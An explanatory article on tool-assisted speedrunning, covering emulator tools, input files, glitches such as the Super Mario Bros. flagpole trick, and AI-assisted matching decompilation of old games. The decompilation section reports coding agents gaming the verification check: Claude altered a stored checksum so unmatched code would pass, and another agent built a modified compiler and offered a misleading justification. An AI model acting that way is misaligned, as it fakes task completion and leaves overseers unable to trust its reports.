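# Tool-assisted speedruns and brute-force search over controller inputs

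## What a tool-assisted speedrun is and where the tools came from

A tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, is a file of timed controller inputs that completes a video game, or some goal within a game, as fast as its author can manage. The author makes it with an emulator, a program that imitates a console and runs its games on another machine. An emulator can slow a game down, pause it and return it to an earlier moment, so the author can retry each passage as often as needed and keep only the inputs that worked. On playback, the game runs at normal speed from beginning to end and looks as if an impossibly good player were controlling it.

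People who play live, without these tools, make real-time runs. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), a paper that classifies glitches in old games, quotes a definition of this older practice as going from the first necessary button press to the last in as little time as possible. A mistake in the last level can ruin a real-time run, but a TAS author can undo it and therefore take risks that no live player would. The two crafts also need different talents, according to Joel Yliluoma, the Finnish programmer who founded TASVideos, the main archive of these files, and who goes by Bisqwit online. In *Interview of Bisqwit for September 2005 issue of GEE* (Bisqwit, 2005), he said that tool-assisted work requires an eye for which actions are faster and for "what kind of programming errors to expect in the game", while quick reactions hardly matter. Ten minutes of a platform game might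 take from two hours to six months to make.

A run of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, a Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) game, can illustrate most of the terms. Lord_Tom and Mitjitsu submitted it to TASVideos in May 2009 (*Submission #2245*, 2009), and it finishes in 10 minutes 26.42 seconds.

### The tools

A frame is one step of the game's clock. TASVideos' *Glossary of terms* puts it at about 1/60 of a second on most consoles, or 1/50 on European ones. Some games read the controller more or less often than once a frame, but the author usually decides once per frame which buttons are down. The *Super Mario Bros. 3* run lasts 37,647 frames.

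The input file is the list of those decisions. Authors also call it a movie, although it contains no pictures. *fm2.txt*, from the NES emulator FCEUX, describes a plain-text format for the file. A short header gives the emulator's version and a checksum of the game, so that nobody accidentally replays the inputs on a different edition. After the header, each frame has its own line, with eight characters for the controller's eight buttons. For example, "R......A" means that right and A are pressed and the other six buttons are not. The header doesn't give the run's length, because that is the number of frame lines.

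With frame advance, the emulator stays paused and runs one frame each time the author presses a key, which gives the author time to think about each frame's input. A savestate is a full copy of the emulated machine's memory and processor state that the author can reload at any time. The beginner's guide at TASVideos combines the two in an exercise to find the first frame at which a game's title screen accepts the Start button. Suppose Start clearly works by frame 200. The author reloads an early savestate, presses Start at frame 100 instead, and steps forward to see whether the screen fades. If it doesn't, the answer lies between 101 and 200, and the author tries 150 next. About seven more reloads are enough to find the frame. The guide says much of the craft consists of repeating this procedure to find things harder than one button press.

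Each return to an earlier savestate followed by new input is a rerecord. If the author goes back to frame 5,000 while recording, the emulator deletes the old input from that frame on and, according to a technical page at TASVideos, adds one to a counter in the file. Lord_Tom and Mitjitsu's counter stood at 38,669, a little over one rerecord per frame. The number is only a rough measure of attempts. When redrum331, in *Rerecord count definition*, wondered at the work behind a count of almost 200,000, an emulator programmer answered that some files wrongly count savestates loaded by scripts, which greatly inflates the total.

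### The task as a shortest-path problem

All of this has a compact formal statement. Let s(t) be the complete state of the emulated machine at frame t, and a(t) the set of buttons down on that frame. Then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

where the console's circuits and the game's program together fix the function f, and s(0) is the state at power-on. Let G be the set of states that count as having finished. The task is to find the smallest T for which some sequence of inputs a(0), a(1), …, a(T−1) brings the machine to a state s(T) in G. (If the clock stops at the last necessary button press, as in the definition above, G also has to include states from which the game reaches its ending with nobody touching the controller.)

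The state must be complete because a still picture of Mario in mid-air does not show whether he is rising or falling, so it cannot determine the next frame. For this reason, *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021), which counts how many different situations an Atari player can reach from a given one, treats the contents of the console's memory as the real state. A state can also include too much. The emulator's saved states in that study contain the frame number, so the same situation reached at frame 5 and at frame 6 would count as two. A program that compares routes would then fail to detect that two of them had reached the same situation.

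The number of possible inputs depends partly on which button combinations one chooses to allow. Eight buttons give 2⁸ = 256 combinations per frame, so there are 256 to the power of 37,647 possible files as long as the example run, a number with more than 90,000 digits. An ordinary controller does not let a player press left and right at once, and excluding opposite directions leaves 144 combinations per frame. This exclusion can make a large difference to a run. *Making a PICO-8 TAS* (Jaffray, 2016) points out that holding left and right together in *Zelda II* makes the hero move absurdly fast, which a TAS uses to get through the game.

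Speedrunners also choose the goal. An "any%" run finishes the game by any route, and a "100%" run collects everything first. In *Celeste Classic*, the small game Jaffray's article is about, 100% means collecting all 18 strawberries, while the fastest known any% route collects one.

If any file reaches G, a shortest one exists, because T is a whole number. For *Super Mario Bros.*, however, *Speedrunning and path integrals* (2024) notes that there is no proof that the best trajectory is unique and no theoretical tool for constructing one. A published TAS shows that T frames are enough, but does not by itself show that T−1 frames are too few.

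Speedrun authors stay close to a run that already works. *Automated Game Design Learning* (2017), a paper on programs that learn a game's rules by playing it, proposes the same approach for software. The program would start from points along a recorded speedrun and branch out from there, because the tree of possible inputs is too broad and deep for a naive search. Programs that try inputs automatically work on short stretches of an existing run.

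### Why the inputs are enough

The equation has no random term. If f is a fixed function, the starting state and the inputs determine every later state, so a small file that lists the inputs is enough to record a run. Eight buttons fit in one byte, so a bare list of the inputs in the 2009 run would take under 38 kilobytes, and less after compression. The text format uses a full line per frame, so it is larger. An early video of an eleven-minute run of the same game took 40,037,932 bytes, according to Yliluoma's post in the thread that TASVideoAgent opened for that run.

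It is also why anyone can check the record. An early page at TASVideos answers accusations of edited videos, hacked games and doctored savestates by explaining that the file stores only button presses, so viewers can load it with an unmodified copy of the game and watch. Not every kind of recording has this property. In the forum thread *What was the first TAS ever?*, a poster called Warp recalled that recordings of the shooter *Quake* store the positions of players and objects, in which case a forger could put the player at the start of a level on one frame and at the exit on the next, which is impossible with a list of button presses.

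Live play is much harder to authenticate. Tirmazi (2025), in *All Proof of Work But No Proof of Play*, calls provable verification of submitted speedruns an open problem. Checkers rely on human observers, audio analysis, or mathematical study of the game, all of which can fail. One of the four frauds Tirmazi describes is feeding the game a prepared list of inputs and passing the result off as live, in effect presenting a TAS as a real-time run. A replay therefore proves that the inputs reach the goal on a particular emulator, but not how they were produced or whether the original console would behave the same way. People test the console's behavior by playing files back on real hardware.

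Sometimes a replay desyncs, meaning that it departs from the original because the machine's state is no longer the same at some frame. Later inputs then arrive in the wrong situation, and Mario might jump into a wall for the rest of the file. A user of Dolphin, an emulator for Nintendo's GameCube and Wii, gave an example in the thread *desync prevention idea*. A recording runs from power-on to frame 100, where the user saves a state. The user continues to frame 105, loads the state, and records on to frame 200. When played back from power-on, the file goes wrong after frame 100, whereas a file recorded without savestates plays correctly. The savestate probably misses some part of the machine's state, so the recording continues from a slightly different s(100) after the user loads it.

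Another thread, *What actually breaks determinism?*, lists further causes. Memory may hold different values each time the machine is turned on. An emulator may split its work among several processor cores, which finish in no fixed order. A program may take its random numbers from the computer's clock. One contributor's Sega Genesis run kept failing a minute and a half in until they deleted old save data that the game was still reading.

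Jaffray ran into this problem in *Celeste Classic*, where balloons bob up and down from random starting heights. While working out the inputs, Jaffray had fixed the balloons where they were most useful, but in the real game their positions changed each time. Jaffray made every playback the same by setting the seed, the starting value from which the game calculates its "random" numbers. However, none of the roughly 400 seeds Jaffray tried put the balloons in the right places beyond level 13 of 30. So Jaffray picked one seed and added failed dashes to the inputs. A failed dash does not move the character, but it draws a puff of smoke that uses up some random numbers, which changes later balloon heights. With enough failed dashes in the right places, the balloons fit the moves Jaffray had already worked out.

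### From *Doom* to TASVideos

The shooter *Doom* (1993) suited tool-assisted play before anyone had written tools for it, because its recordings, called demos, store only the player's inputs and the game behaved identically on everyone's machine. According to Doomworld's *Epilogue*, a history from December 2003, Uwe Girlich and Steffan Winterfeldt began posting astonishing demos in 1996 to Compet-N, the site for competitive *Doom* records. Nobody knows exactly how they made them, but *Epilogue* says they certainly used slow motion and saved games. Compet-N removed everything the two had submitted because there was no certain way to tell an assisted demo from an unassisted one.

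Open use of such tools started in December 1998, when Andy Kempling released a modified version of *Doom*'s source code. It could record in slow motion and let the player take over at any point while a demo played back, so players could build one recording over several sessions. A later engine, MBF, let them continue from a saved game instead, without waiting for the playback. Esko Koskimaa, Peo Sjöblom and Yonatan Donner opened the first site for these recordings in June 1999. Doomworld's *What are these demos?* comes from that site. The three kept their names off it at first and invited visitors to guess who they were. They also stated that the site was not a competition and that they were not showing off skill. The *Doom* archive DSDA still lists Donner's run of the game's first episode in 4 minutes 28 seconds, dated 13 June 1999. Yliluoma believed that the term "tool-assisted speedrun"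 came from this community.

The *Doom* tools were changes to one game, while tools in an emulator work for nearly every game on a console. According to *Interview of Bisqwit for GameCritics* (Bisqwit, 2004), Famtasia, a Japanese NES emulator, had rerecording from April 2000. A player called Yy used it or something like it for a run of *Super Mario Bros.* that year, and Tokushin followed with a run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 2001. Few people outside Japan seem to have noticed either run.

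In November 2003 a video began to circulate in which a Japanese player, Morimoto, finished *Super Mario Bros. 3* in just over eleven minutes. The TASBot project's timeline dates the run to 20 November. A caption called it a "time attack video" and gave two web addresses, but the video didn't explain how the run was made. Real-time speedrunners considered any help beyond raw human ability cheating. According to Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity*, they saw the run as a fraud best ignored.

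Morimoto had in fact admitted on a personal website that the video did not show live play. The explanation, which survives in translation (Morimoto, 2006), says that the emulator moved in steps of 1/30 of a second, with constant saving and loading, and apologises at length to viewers who had believed in a live player. Most Western readers saw only a machine translation that began "ZURU is carried out", and rumours grew from it. One was that the video had taken two years to make, but the two years in Morimoto's text appear to refer to beating a very hard mode of *Tetris*. Another was that the uneven ticking of the on-screen timer proved that someone had pasted the video together from screenshots. The timer slows down when the screen scrolls, and anyone who replayed the input file could have seen this.

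Yliluoma found the video on 26 November, traced it to Famtasia, and discovered that the files behind it were playable. According to TASVideos' twentieth-anniversary account, he launched a site called NESVideos on or shortly before 6 December 2003 to publish such files, along with better videos and an explanation of how people made them. The first user contribution, a run of *Ghosts 'n Goblins* by Arc, arrived on 15 January 2004. Programmers added rerecording to emulators of other consoles, including the Sega Genesis and Super Nintendo in 2004 and the Nintendo 64 in 2005. The site became TASVideos on 26 November 2006 and had published over 5,000 runs by its twentieth birthday.

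The early NESVideos page calls it a "half truth" that Morimoto worked frame by frame, since people then played in slow motion. Yliluoma still described slow play in August 2004, but a year later he was explaining frame advance. The next tools were editors that lay out the input as a table, with a row for each frame and a column for each button, so that the author can change one cell and watch what follows. The TASVideos site history dates the release of one such editor, TAS Editor 1.0 for FCEUX, to November 2012. BizHawk, the first emulator built from scratch for tool-assisted speedruns, and its editor, TAStudio, appeared the same year.

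### Goals taken literally

These methods have cut the time for *Super Mario Bros. 3* from Morimoto's 11:03.95 to the 10:24.34 that TASVideos' *Goals for Super Mario Bros. 3* now lists for the same kind of run. Runs can also save time in ways a game's designers did not intend. Yliluoma told GEE that close analysis often reveals flaws that let the player skip large parts of a game. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* describes an extreme case, a 45-second run of *Super Mario World* by SethBling. The run makes the console jump straight to the code for the closing credits without completing a single level, which satisfies G if G is "the credits are running".

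TASVideos' *Hoax ’n cheat FAQ* concedes that "Arguably, we do cheat the games", because their programmers had assumed a player with human limits. The practice interests people who study optimization because a search satisfies a person's stated goal to the letter, often by relying on behaviour that nobody intended. In most fields it is hard to reconstruct exactly how that happened, but a TAS author leaves a file that anyone can step through one frame at a time.

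## What published input files show about building a run frame by frame

An input file contains only the attempts that its author kept. On TASVideos, authors submit the file with notes that explain choices the inputs alone can't show, including some ideas that failed.

### The working loop

Building a run starts with planning a route. In *Submission #10733*, styng (2026) explains the route planning for Encore Mode, a part of *Sonic Mania* in which the player can call a second character to help the first. styng begins with Ray the Flying Squirrel, who gains speed quickly in the air, and then picks Tails as the partner because Tails copes better with vertical levels. In the second act of Chemical Plant Zone, styng pushes the active character into an upper corner of the ceiling while calling the partner, who then lands higher up and can leave the normal bounds of the level. The first two of these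 "partner clips" save around 12 seconds and the third saves about half a second. The fourth gives access to a path meant for another character, from which styng can set up a boss skip. styng also finishes the act as Tails, only to make the next skip quicker to set up.

With a route in mind, the author saves a state at the start of a short segment, plays it by frame advance, reloads, tries something else and keeps the fastest version. In *Submission #2964*, HappyLee (2010) describes one such trial in *Super Mario Bros.* On 18 December 2010, HappyLee tested a new way of slowing Mario down in the underwater part of level 8-4, the game's last level, and it saved one frame. Some of HappyLee's other ideas came extremely close, but none worked.

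When an author saves frames in the middle of a run, they can move the later inputs forward by the same number of frames, but the enemies may no longer be in step with them. In an example from TASVideos's page of *Super Mario Bros.* tricks, Mario misses the first of a pair of Goombas (small walking enemies) in level 1-1 if the game starts on frame 33, but stomps it with the same inputs if the game starts on frame 40. The results differ because enemies can affect Mario only on every other frame, and the two starts are an odd number of frames apart. The game's random numbers also change from frame to frame, which authors handle by adjusting the timing of inputs. After a change, the author replays the old inputs until something goes wrong, redoes that passage and continues from there.

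### Comparing two attempts

Authors compare two attempts from the same savestate by looking at a few numbers from the game's memory at the same frame, mainly the character's position and speed. They could pick the attempt that took fewer frames if both ended in the same state, but that rarely happens.

Neither number is enough by itself. In *Super Mario World*, Mario's running speed oscillates between three values, so an author who compares two attempts on a single frame might just catch them at different points of the oscillation. *Super Mario World small only TAS*, by thegreginator and skamastaG, uses a trick that freezes the speed at the highest value. Higher speed isn't always better. In *Sonic Mania*, styng's fastest way to start from rest is the spin dash, a move the character can begin only at a horizontal speed between −1 and 1. Pressing the opposite direction on flat ground stops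 a character moving at exactly 8, but a slower character's speed first changes to 8 or −8.

The ranking also depends on how time is measured. In *Submission #10775*, itsPersonnal, THC98 and colleagues (2026) reset *Sonic Adventure 2* at the end of each stage, on the frame when the game has saved, to avoid waiting for the results animation. This saves real time but makes no difference under their own timing method, which excludes menus. Their run takes 25 minutes 52 seconds from start to finish, 15:30.17 by their own method and 15:28.62 by the game's timer. They prioritized real time wherever the measures disagreed.

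*Super Mario Bros.* divides each pixel into 16 sub-pixels, which it tracks but does not draw, so two attempts can look identical on screen and still differ in position by up to 15/16 of a pixel. Speed uses the same unit, and *A Comprehensive Super Mario Bros. Disassembly* (doppelganger, 2012), a commented listing of the game's machine code, gives Mario's top running speed as 40 sub-pixels per frame, or 2.5 pixels. At that speed, the sub-pixel position alternates between two values half a pixel apart, and Mario reaches the other 14 only if the run's author disturbs his movement. According to TASVideos, pressing left for one frame while running right lowers the sub-pixel value by one unit, and the author can repeat this until a jump into a wall leaves Mario partly inside it.

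Vertical speed also has a fraction. Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./Notes* describes how gravity adds to this fraction until it overflows into a whole pixel, and suggests, without confirming it, that a remainder from one fall may affect the next jump. doppelganger's listing seems to rule this out on land, because the code that starts a jump sets the fraction to zero. An author comparing two attempts just before a jump can therefore ignore the vertical remainder, but not the horizontal one.

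### When saved frames are worth nothing

*Super Mario Bros.* moves to a new level only at fixed intervals. Whenever the screen goes black between levels, the game waits until the total time so far reaches the next multiple of 21 frames, about 0.35 seconds. TASVideos' examples amount to a simple formula: if a level takes k frames, the player pays for

N + 21 × ⌈k/21⌉

where N is the minimum length of the black screen and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A level finished in 1 frame or in 21 costs the same, and one finished in 22 costs 21 more. Speedrunners call each interval a framerule. Only the last level, which has no such wait after it, can be improved by a single frame, and HappyLee's improvement was there.

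A poster in *A different slightly faster way to 1-1 FPG* puts the fastest possible finish of level 1-1 at 1,289 frames after power-on, and the slowest that still ties the TAS at 1,310. An author can therefore waste about 20 frames there without changing the final time. HappyLee did something like this in level 4-2. The fastest way to the exit, through the top layer of bricks, still misses the next boundary by two frames, so HappyLee chose to go through the bottom of the floor, which looked better. Someone judging that passage from the input file alone might take it for a mistake.

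### The flagpole glitch

Most levels of *Super Mario Bros.* end at a flagpole that stands on a solid block. Mario grabs the pole and stays on it until the flag reaches the bottom, then hops off and walks to a castle. The flagpole glitch skips the wait for the flag by having Mario grab the pole from inside the block.

A programmer called -7 worked out the game's test for touching the pole from the machine code, in *Super Mario Bros. 1 bugs and mechanics explained*. Mario has to overlap a piece of the pole, and his horizontal position in whole pixels has to leave a remainder of 6, 7, 8 or 9 when divided by 16. The test doesn't check whether he is inside something solid. In doppelganger's listing, a routine called FlagpoleSlide then presses "down" for the player until Mario's vertical position, measured from the top of the screen, reaches 158. A later routine presses "right" to walk him to the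 castle. If Mario grabs the pole from inside the block at its foot, he has little or nothing left to slide down, which is probably why the game goes straight to the walk. He also gets only 100 points for the flag.

To get inside the block, Mario has to get around a second rule. When he partly enters a solid object, the game pushes him in the direction opposite to his steering. This pushes him back out if the player is steering into the wall. But if Mario enters from the left and the player presses left, the game pushes him right, further into the block.

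Darpey's *Gif Tutorial (large file sizes)* gives the inputs for level 1-1. Mario must first land on the first pixel of the third block from the top of the staircase, with B (the run button) released.

| Frame | Input |
|---|---|
| First frame of the running animation after landing | Right only |
| Next 2 frames | Add B |
| Following frame | Start a full jump with A, and hold everything until it is complete |
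| On reaching the flagpole's block, for 3 frames | Release A and B, hold left |
| Fourth frame there | Jump |

The first three rows bring Mario to the block with a suitable sub-pixel value. The speedrunner darbian called this the biggest obstacle in Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros*. The value is always the same when a level loads, and simply holding right and B changes it the same way every time, which in 1-1 produces a value for which the trick fails. Briefly releasing B changes Mario's speed and therefore his sub-pixel value when he reaches the block. According to Darpey, if the player gets this part right, Mario enters the block even if the rest is wrong. The three frames of left then draw him in through the push-out rule, and the last jump presumably brings him up against the pole.

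When one input fails, the same input a frame later may still work. *8-3 Flagpole Glitch Setup/Knowledge Base*, a guide to the same trick in another level, lists the position that results from pressing B at eleven different times, from four frames early to six frames late. Pressing B on the intended frame or two frames late works, but pressing it one frame late fails. An author who tried one frame late and then gave up would miss the second solution.

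Each successful use saves at most one 21-frame interval, and often saves nothing. In 1-1, the player must also come within four frames of perfect play in the section with the underground coin room, or the level ends in the same interval as before. darbian gained 42 frames from two uses in October 2016, according to Kotaku's *Why The Super Mario Bros. World Record Has Been Broken So Many* (2016), so Motherboard's figure of roughly 1.3 seconds can't be the saving from one.

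In level 8-3 of the TAS, the glitch would lose time. It would leave the game's timer at 343, and a last digit of 3 sets off three fireworks that the player has to wait through. HappyLee's *Submission #1962* (2008), a run through all the levels, leaves the glitch out of 2-1 because the timer would end in 6, which also sets off fireworks. Live players use the glitch in 8-3, presumably because their timer ends in a different digit.

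### From input files to live play

In *Submission #1891*, sent to TASVideos on 19 March 2008, klmz (2008) used a harder version of the glitch in level 8-2, bouncing Mario off a Bullet Bill (a large flying bullet) and into the block. The run was 21 frames faster than the published one, and klmz calculated that it would have been 126 frames faster without the time spent setting up the glitch. The input file doesn't show who found the glitch. TASVideos credits klmz, but klmz thanks other people in the notes for information about the "legendary flagpole-stuck glitch", and a poster in the discussion thought someone else had found it.

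Another poster in that thread stated flatly that the trick was not possible in real time. This was a reasonable guess, but nobody had tested it much. mav's *Trying to find new ways to make flagpole glitch RTA viable* describes what happened next ("RTA", for real-time attack, means live play). In late 2015, a player called DoorTK worked out a setup and performed the glitch live on an emulator. The following February, mav found a setup that worked consistently, and eventually performed the glitch on a console. darbian then did it fast enough to save the 21 frames.

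The trick was still too hard to attempt in every run. In September 2016 the glitch hunter sockfolder found a much easier setup. Kosmic, another record holder, told Kotaku that sockfolder had written a program to find it. Within weeks both Kosmic and darbian were using the setup in record runs. darbian gave up half of the 42 frames the trick saved by using a slower method in level 4-2, where the fast one was harder and depended partly on luck. darbian told Motherboard that even with the easier setup, a player might succeed roughly 30% of the time on a good day.

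### Rerecord counts

The rerecord counter is an unreliable measure of this work. For *Sonic Adventure 2*'s Dark Story, the file that itsPersonnal and colleagues submitted in October 2026 shows 2,199,705 rerecords over 93,133 frames, or about 24 per frame. styng's *Sonic Mania* file, from September, is slightly longer at 98,605 frames but shows only 26,499 rerecords, about one for every four frames. These counts don't mean that the first run took 83 times as much work as the second. itsPersonnal and colleagues say their count is inaccurate because of their working methods and the version of the emulator they used, and they guess that the real number is around 4 million.

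Scripts can inflate the rerecord count. A poster in *Movie statistics and rerecords* doubted that anyone had reached 860,000 by hand, because that would take ten days without a break at one rerecord per second. At that rate, the rerecords in the *Sonic Adventure 2* file would take over 25 days, which is a lot but not impossible for four authors working over a long period.

Other errors make the count too low. In *My rerecord count is not right*, a user whose file showed 58 rerecords believed the true number was over 500. The likely explanation was that their editor adds one only when the author changes input earlier than the last edit. Copying inputs into a new file can also reset the counter to zero, according to TASVideos' *Tool-Assisted Speedrunning World Records*. Posters in *Opinions on rerecord count* mention published runs that list one or two rerecords. The count can be too high when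 an author continues somebody else's file, because the counter is stored in the file and still includes the earlier attempts.

Even an accurate rerecord count would leave out what an author learned from earlier runs. HappyLee's 2010 file of *Super Mario Bros.* has 17,868 frames and 9,739 rerecords. SMBistic's file in *Submission #7110* (2021) has the same number of frames but only 2,666 rerecords, and by then HappyLee's solution had been public for ten years.

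A high rerecord count is no evidence that a run is optimal, either. An author can use thousands of rerecords to polish one route without trying a faster one, and the file will still replay perfectly. Expert opinion is not much more reliable. In 2008, several posters were surprised that klmz could still improve on the published *Super Mario Bros.* run. In 2010, HappyLee announced beating a later klmz run by one frame, and in the same notes described that run as one of the most unbeatable on the site.

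## Reading the program: memory watching, disassembly and decompilation

A replay shows what a game does with one list of inputs. To predict what it would do with inputs nobody has tried, glitch hunters look at the program itself. They start with the values it keeps in memory and, if those aren't enough, read the instructions that change them.

### Watching memory

A console's memory consists of bytes, each with a numbered address and a value from 0 to 255. An emulator can display any of them while a game runs, but nothing in memory marks one byte as the hero's health. Players find it by elimination. Suppose the hero of a Super Nintendo (SNES) game has three units of health. The player lists every address that holds a 3, lets an enemy hit the hero, and keeps only the addresses that have changed to 2. The SNES has 131,072 bytes of main memory, so if the values were evenly spread, about 512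 addresses would pass the first test and about two would pass both. Real memory has many repeated values, and some games store health in another form, so the search usually takes more rounds. For a value that doesn't appear on screen, such as speed, the player can look for bytes that change only when the hero speeds up or slows down.

In a TASVideos thread on the SNES version of *Prince of Persia*, one player had found the memory addresses for the prince's health (000508) and his enemy's health (00050B), and was still looking for the clock's. An author who displays the values at such addresses can see that a glitch has changed one even when the screen looks normal.

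An emulator can also report which instruction changes a given address. This helps people find the relevant code, but they still have to guess what the value at that address means. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes an AI coding agent, Claude Code, exploring the Game Boy Advance game *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*. The agent correctly found a value that fell whenever Klonoa took damage, and the instruction that lowered it. But it then wrongly claimed that Klonoa drops a "dream stone" when hit, because it had assumed the game was similar to *Sonic*.

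### From machine code to source code

A disassembler translates a game's machine code, one instruction at a time, into a form that people can read. The listing of *Super Mario Bros.* that helped explain the flagpole glitch is a disassembly. A reader can use it to work out where Mario must be to touch the pole, instead of testing each position.

The translation takes some judgment, because instructions and data are both just bytes. In an example from GambiConf, a table of addresses wrongly read as code becomes a dozen valid but meaningless instructions. Finding the functions, the self-contained pieces that make up a program, is also difficult. For *Klonoa*, one disassembler found 93, a second tool added about 300, and more searching with Claude Code brought the total to 663. The game reaches roughly a fifth of its functions only through addresses stored in tables, so following only the direct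 calls would miss them.

Programmers wrote most Nintendo 64 games in C, a language that a compiler turns into machine code. Decompilation is the attempt to recover the C. Fans of old games prefer a strict version called matching decompilation, in which the new C must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* gives a small example from the racing game *Snowboard Kids 2*. Eleven instructions become a single choice in C, which passes 4 to another function if a number is below 4 and otherwise passes the number itself. The C is much easier to read, but as Lewis says, it doesn't explain what the number is for or why it must be at least 4.

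The exact comparison is important because source code can look right and be wrong. *DecompileBench* (2025) compared six conventional decompilers with six that use language models. The language models' output was easier to understand, but its functional correctness was 52.2% lower. In a matching project, C that does the wrong thing compiles to different bytes, so the comparison fails. The comparison can't check names and comments, because the compiler discards them. A glitch hunter can therefore rely on matched code to learn how the game behaves, but a function's name may be a mistaken guess.

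### Decompilation with language models

Matching a whole game often took a team several years. Lewis started on *Snowboard Kids 2* in September 2024 and at first used AI agents as assistants. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, from December 2025, describes a new method in which a script ran unattended for hours at a time, choosing the easiest remaining function and handing it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Three weeks of this produced more progress than the previous three months. Lewis estimated that Claude could eventually match about 79% of the functions.

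In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis reports that the matched share of the code then grew from around 25% to 58%, and to about 75% after Lewis began to prioritize functions that resembled ones already matched. Progress stopped in early January with 157 functions left, and further work reduced that number to 124. Claude more or less gave up on functions of over 1,000 instructions, and did badly with graphics and vector mathematics. For months, neither Claude nor Lewis could match a function of only 86 instructions that computes an inverse square root.

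Progress later resumed, and Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function matched. The announcement appeared no later than 30 May, according to Latent Space's *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* (2026). OpenAI's newer Codex 5.5 model seemed the most effective on the last ten functions. Lewis still considers the volunteers who answered questions and matched functions more important than any model.

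Lewis's figures come from one project, with methods that kept changing. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes a more controlled test on 60 functions from two other unfinished projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and conventional tools together matched an average of 74% over three runs of each set, with the model limited to 12 attempts per function. Twelve functions failed in every run. The same author then began decompiling *Klonoa*, released in 2001, and had matched 51% of its code by size when an account of that project was published.

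Sometimes the agents got around the check, and the resulting matches were not evidence about the original game. When Claude couldn't match one *Snowboard Kids 2* function, it changed the stored checksum that the result had to equal, and Lewis had to undo all the work done since. On *Klonoa*, an agent made a modified copy of the compiler. The author at first accepted its explanation that such an early game might have been built with an unknown compiler version, until people with more decompilation experience dismissed it.

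The work also turned up features that ordinary play had missed. Lewis found an unknown cheat code while documenting the cheat system. In *Klonoa*, Claude Code found a minigame on the screen for deleting saved data that nobody seems to have noticed in 25 years. The player enters that screen with a five-button combination at startup, and can open the minigame by holding Up while entering and then pressing Select.

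Language models may help beginners most. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, found that using them raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and some of the models' false statements did harm. Fans are divided over the use of AI. In November 2026, Read Only Memo advertised one new entry in its *Decompilation projects and N64 recompiled list* as "100% AI-free" and called many others "slop".

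### How players get a game to overwrite its own memory

Knowing where a game keeps its values is especially useful when a player can make the game read or write at the wrong address. Suppose a program stores data for ten levels in a table at address 1000, with four bytes per level. To load level i, counting from 0, it reads from address 1000 + 4i. If a glitch sets i to 60, the program reads from address 1240, far beyond the table, and treats the bytes there as level data. If the hero's horizontal position is stored there, the player can choose its value by standing in the right place. Players can use item counts and timers in the same way. A write to the wrong address is even more useful, since it can change the current level directly.

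Many programs also use pointers, variables that hold an address. A pointer becomes stale when the program has finished with the data at that address but doesn't clear the pointer. *Overlay Corruption*, by spannerisms, describes something similar in *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past*. The game can start to alter a room while a pointer still holds a value from an unrelated task. It then reads whatever is at that address, even program code, as a list of objects for the room, which creates invisible pits in the floor.

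*Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (Challenger, 2026) uses such a fault to skip 15 of the game's 20 levels in the first minute. When the player selects Game End in the pause menu, the game runs for one more frame before it quits. Challenger selects it on the last frame before the prince enters another room, so the game spends the extra frame loading and drawing that room after it has already dismantled part of its data. The pointers for pieces of loose rubble are stale by then, and the rubble appears as a cloud of garbage somewhere on the screen. If the prince overlaps the cloud on that frame, the game writes a value where it shouldn't, which can overwrite the current level, the prince's health, the pointer to his graphics or the switches for cheats.

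The player controls the result mainly through position. In an earlier forum post, Challenger reported a warp to level 8 from one hole in the first level and a warp to level 6 from another. The game remains playable afterwards, with some damage. The clock stays on the screen because part of the game's data is still set to level 1, but saving, quitting and continuing can fix this. Challenger lets the prince die as he touches the exit of level 17, because the game would otherwise get stuck at the start of level 20.

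This glitch didn't come from reading code. *NhatNM's SNES Prince of Persia in 31:31.48* mentions that someone had shared it on YouTube, but NhatNM couldn't control its side effects. The TASVideos judge reproduced it and rejected the run for not using it. Players then worked out by experiment which places led where. Challenger's *Prince of Persia (SNES) "warp glitch" TAS* (2021) took 26,424 frames, and the 2026 version is 258 frames shorter.

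In the extreme form of memory manipulation, arbitrary code execution, players arrange bytes that the console then runs as a program.

### What kinds of fault cause glitches

Memory corruption produces some of the most spectacular skips, but it causes few of the glitches that players have documented. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* uses an existing classification of security flaws to sort 237 glitches from four Mario games by the software fault that seems to cause each one.

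| Kind of fault | *Super Mario Bros.* | *Super Mario Bros. 3* | *Super Mario World* | *Super Mario 64* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, order and leftover state | 9 | 22 | 14 | 62 | 107 |
| Handling of unusual situations | 4 | 11 | 6 | 25 | 46 |
| Unchecked or badly stored values | 16 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 42 |
| Faulty game logic | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| Badly placed level boundaries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
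| Misuse of a function's result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All glitches | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Only ten of the 237 glitches fall under the headings for reading or writing outside the proper area of memory. The largest group, with 32, is incomplete cleanup. If Mario dies from a hammer while climbing a vine in *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, he can restart the level climbing a vine that isn't there. Another 17 glitches, all in *Super Mario 64*, come from a delay between checking a condition and relying on it. When Mario picks up a rabbit called MIPS, the game checks that he is inside the level. When he puts it down, the game moves him back slightly without checking again, so he can pass through a locked door if his back is to it.

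Seven of the paper's categories, covering 58 glitches, have no counterpart in the standard list of software weaknesses. One of these categories is corrections that create new errors, like the rule that pushes Mario further into a wall.

The share of glitches caused by unchecked or badly stored values falls over time, from half in *Super Mario Bros.* to 5% in *Super Mario 64*. The paper suggests that the programmers gained experience and better tools while the games became more complex, growing from about 8,000 lines of code to more than 600,000.

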